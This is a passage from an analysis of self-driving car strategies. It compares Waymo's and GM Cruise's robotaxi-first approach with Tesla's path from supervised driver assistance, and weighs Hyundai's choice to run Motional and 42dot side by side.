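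For a while, GM, like Hyundai, controlled a company with a working Level 4 robotaxi but couldn't deliver Level 2++ to its own customers. Both were large carmakers that ran a robotaxi company at arm's length and had a separate in-house team for driver assistance. They had little else in common, which suggests that releasing robotaxis first is a normal result of that arrangement rather than something peculiar to Korea. However, two companies are a small sample, and GM at least had a highway driver-assistance system to sell.

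GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had already lost its California permits and much of the public's trust because of a pedestrian accident in 2023.

GM then moved Cruise's technology and about half of Cruise's staff into its personal-car programme. In October 2025 GM said it was using Cruise's simulation tools, and AI models trained on Cruise's 5 million driverless miles, to develop a highway system that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. The system is due in 2028 on the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, which will have lidar.

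If GM delivers, it will be the best evidence so far that a robotaxi programme can help a carmaker's personal cars. But GM has an interest in saying its $10 billion produced something useful, and nobody outside the company knows how much of Cruise's work will be in the Cadillac. The transfer also began only after GM had shut the robotaxi business and combined the engineering teams.

### The case for starting with robotaxis

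Waymo argues that a company can't get to full self-driving by gradually improving driver assistance, and calls that approach a "false summit". Lambert (2026) reads this as a dig at Tesla (*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*).

The earlier calculation about supervised driving supports Waymo's approach. A supervised car that makes one critical error every 10,000 miles may delight customers and convince the company that it is almost ready to drive itself. But the system would still have to improve about a hundredfold, possibly with sensors the company chose because they were cheap. A robotaxi company works on driving without supervision from the start, on a few streets and with whatever sensors it needs.

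Tesla's driverless rides weaken the argument but don't refute it. They show that a company can start with driver assistance and later remove the driver, at least in zones it has selected. The rides don't yet establish that the cars are safe enough, because 10 million miles, some of which may have been supervised, are far too few to compare fatal crashes.

The bigger objection is that a robotaxi company may spend a decade and billions of dollars before it earns much, and growth doesn't necessarily fix that. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September. Over the third quarter, however, it drove 18% more miles in the state than in the second quarter but gave 3% fewer rides, and 47.9% of its third-quarter miles there had no passenger. Hubbard thinks Waymo may have been adding cars ahead of demand or preparing new areas, so the share of empty miles could fall again.

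At 44 cents a mile, the running cost in the earlier example, a robotaxi that drives empty 47.9% of the time costs 84 cents for each mile with a passenger. Human drivers also travel empty between fares, so this doesn't eliminate the robotaxi's advantage. But Waymo still needs to reduce empty driving even with thousands of cars, though this was supposed to get easier as the fleet grew, and Motional has hardly started with its two dozen.

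### The case for starting with personal cars

A carmaker that starts with supervised cars earns money from them while it develops its software. Its customers buy the sensors, and they correct the software's mistakes wherever they drive, not just in the districts a robotaxi company has selected. *Cybercab Scale-up* (Paxton, 2026) describes Tesla as betting that software trained this way will let it enter new cities faster than Waymo.

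So far the bet looks reasonable. Tesla went from a couple of dozen driverless cars in spring to robotaxis in eight cities by December, whereas Waymo needed ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. This comparison overstates Tesla's achievement, because Tesla started its service after others had shown that the idea worked and after AI had improved greatly. Rapid growth is also weak evidence of safety. Shortly before The Next Web's report on Austin, a passenger filmed a Tesla robotaxi driving through a row of plastic bollards.

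The best objection to starting with personal cars is that a carmaker has to choose the hardware before it knows what driverless operation will require. A robotaxi company that finds it needs another sensor can refit or replace a few hundred cars. Tesla can't easily do that for millions of Hardware 3 cars, and their owners remember its promises about self-driving.

Hyundai would make the same mistake in 2028 if it suggested to buyers of its first cars without lidar that a future update will let them sleep at the wheel. The limited hardware does no harm as long as Hyundai sells these as cars that drivers must supervise.

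### The case for running both

Nobody knew in 2020 whether robotaxis or supervised cars would lead to useful automation first. Paying for both was good insurance for Hyundai, because one failure wouldn't leave it with nothing. This has already helped, since Atria's delay didn't hold up the Las Vegas launch and Motional's crisis in 2024 didn't stop 42dot.

Separate teams can also build what each product needs. Motional didn't have to make its software work without lidar, and 42dot didn't have to wait for a safety case for driverless operation. When Hyundai extends Atria to Level 4, it will own a company that already knows how to get permits, run remote assistance and recover a stranded car. XPeng will have to learn all of this from the start, as Tesla did.

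Hyundai pays for two development efforts, and the teams learn from each other only if the company makes them share their work. Tesla also runs both robotaxis and personal cars, but they use one family of software, so a fix for a supervised car in Ohio can also improve a robotaxi in Texas. At Hyundai, Motional has to pass what it learns on the Las Vegas Strip to 42dot, which has different sensors, code and managers.

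GM's experience strengthens the objection. GM kept its two programmes apart for years and combined them when it could no longer justify the cost of the robotaxi. Hyundai can still combine its own without closing Motional, but it is adding systems first. In late 2029 it expects to run Motional's software in its robotaxis, Atria in its newest personal cars, and Nvidia's software in the cars it sold the year before, and it will have to keep all three safe and up to date.
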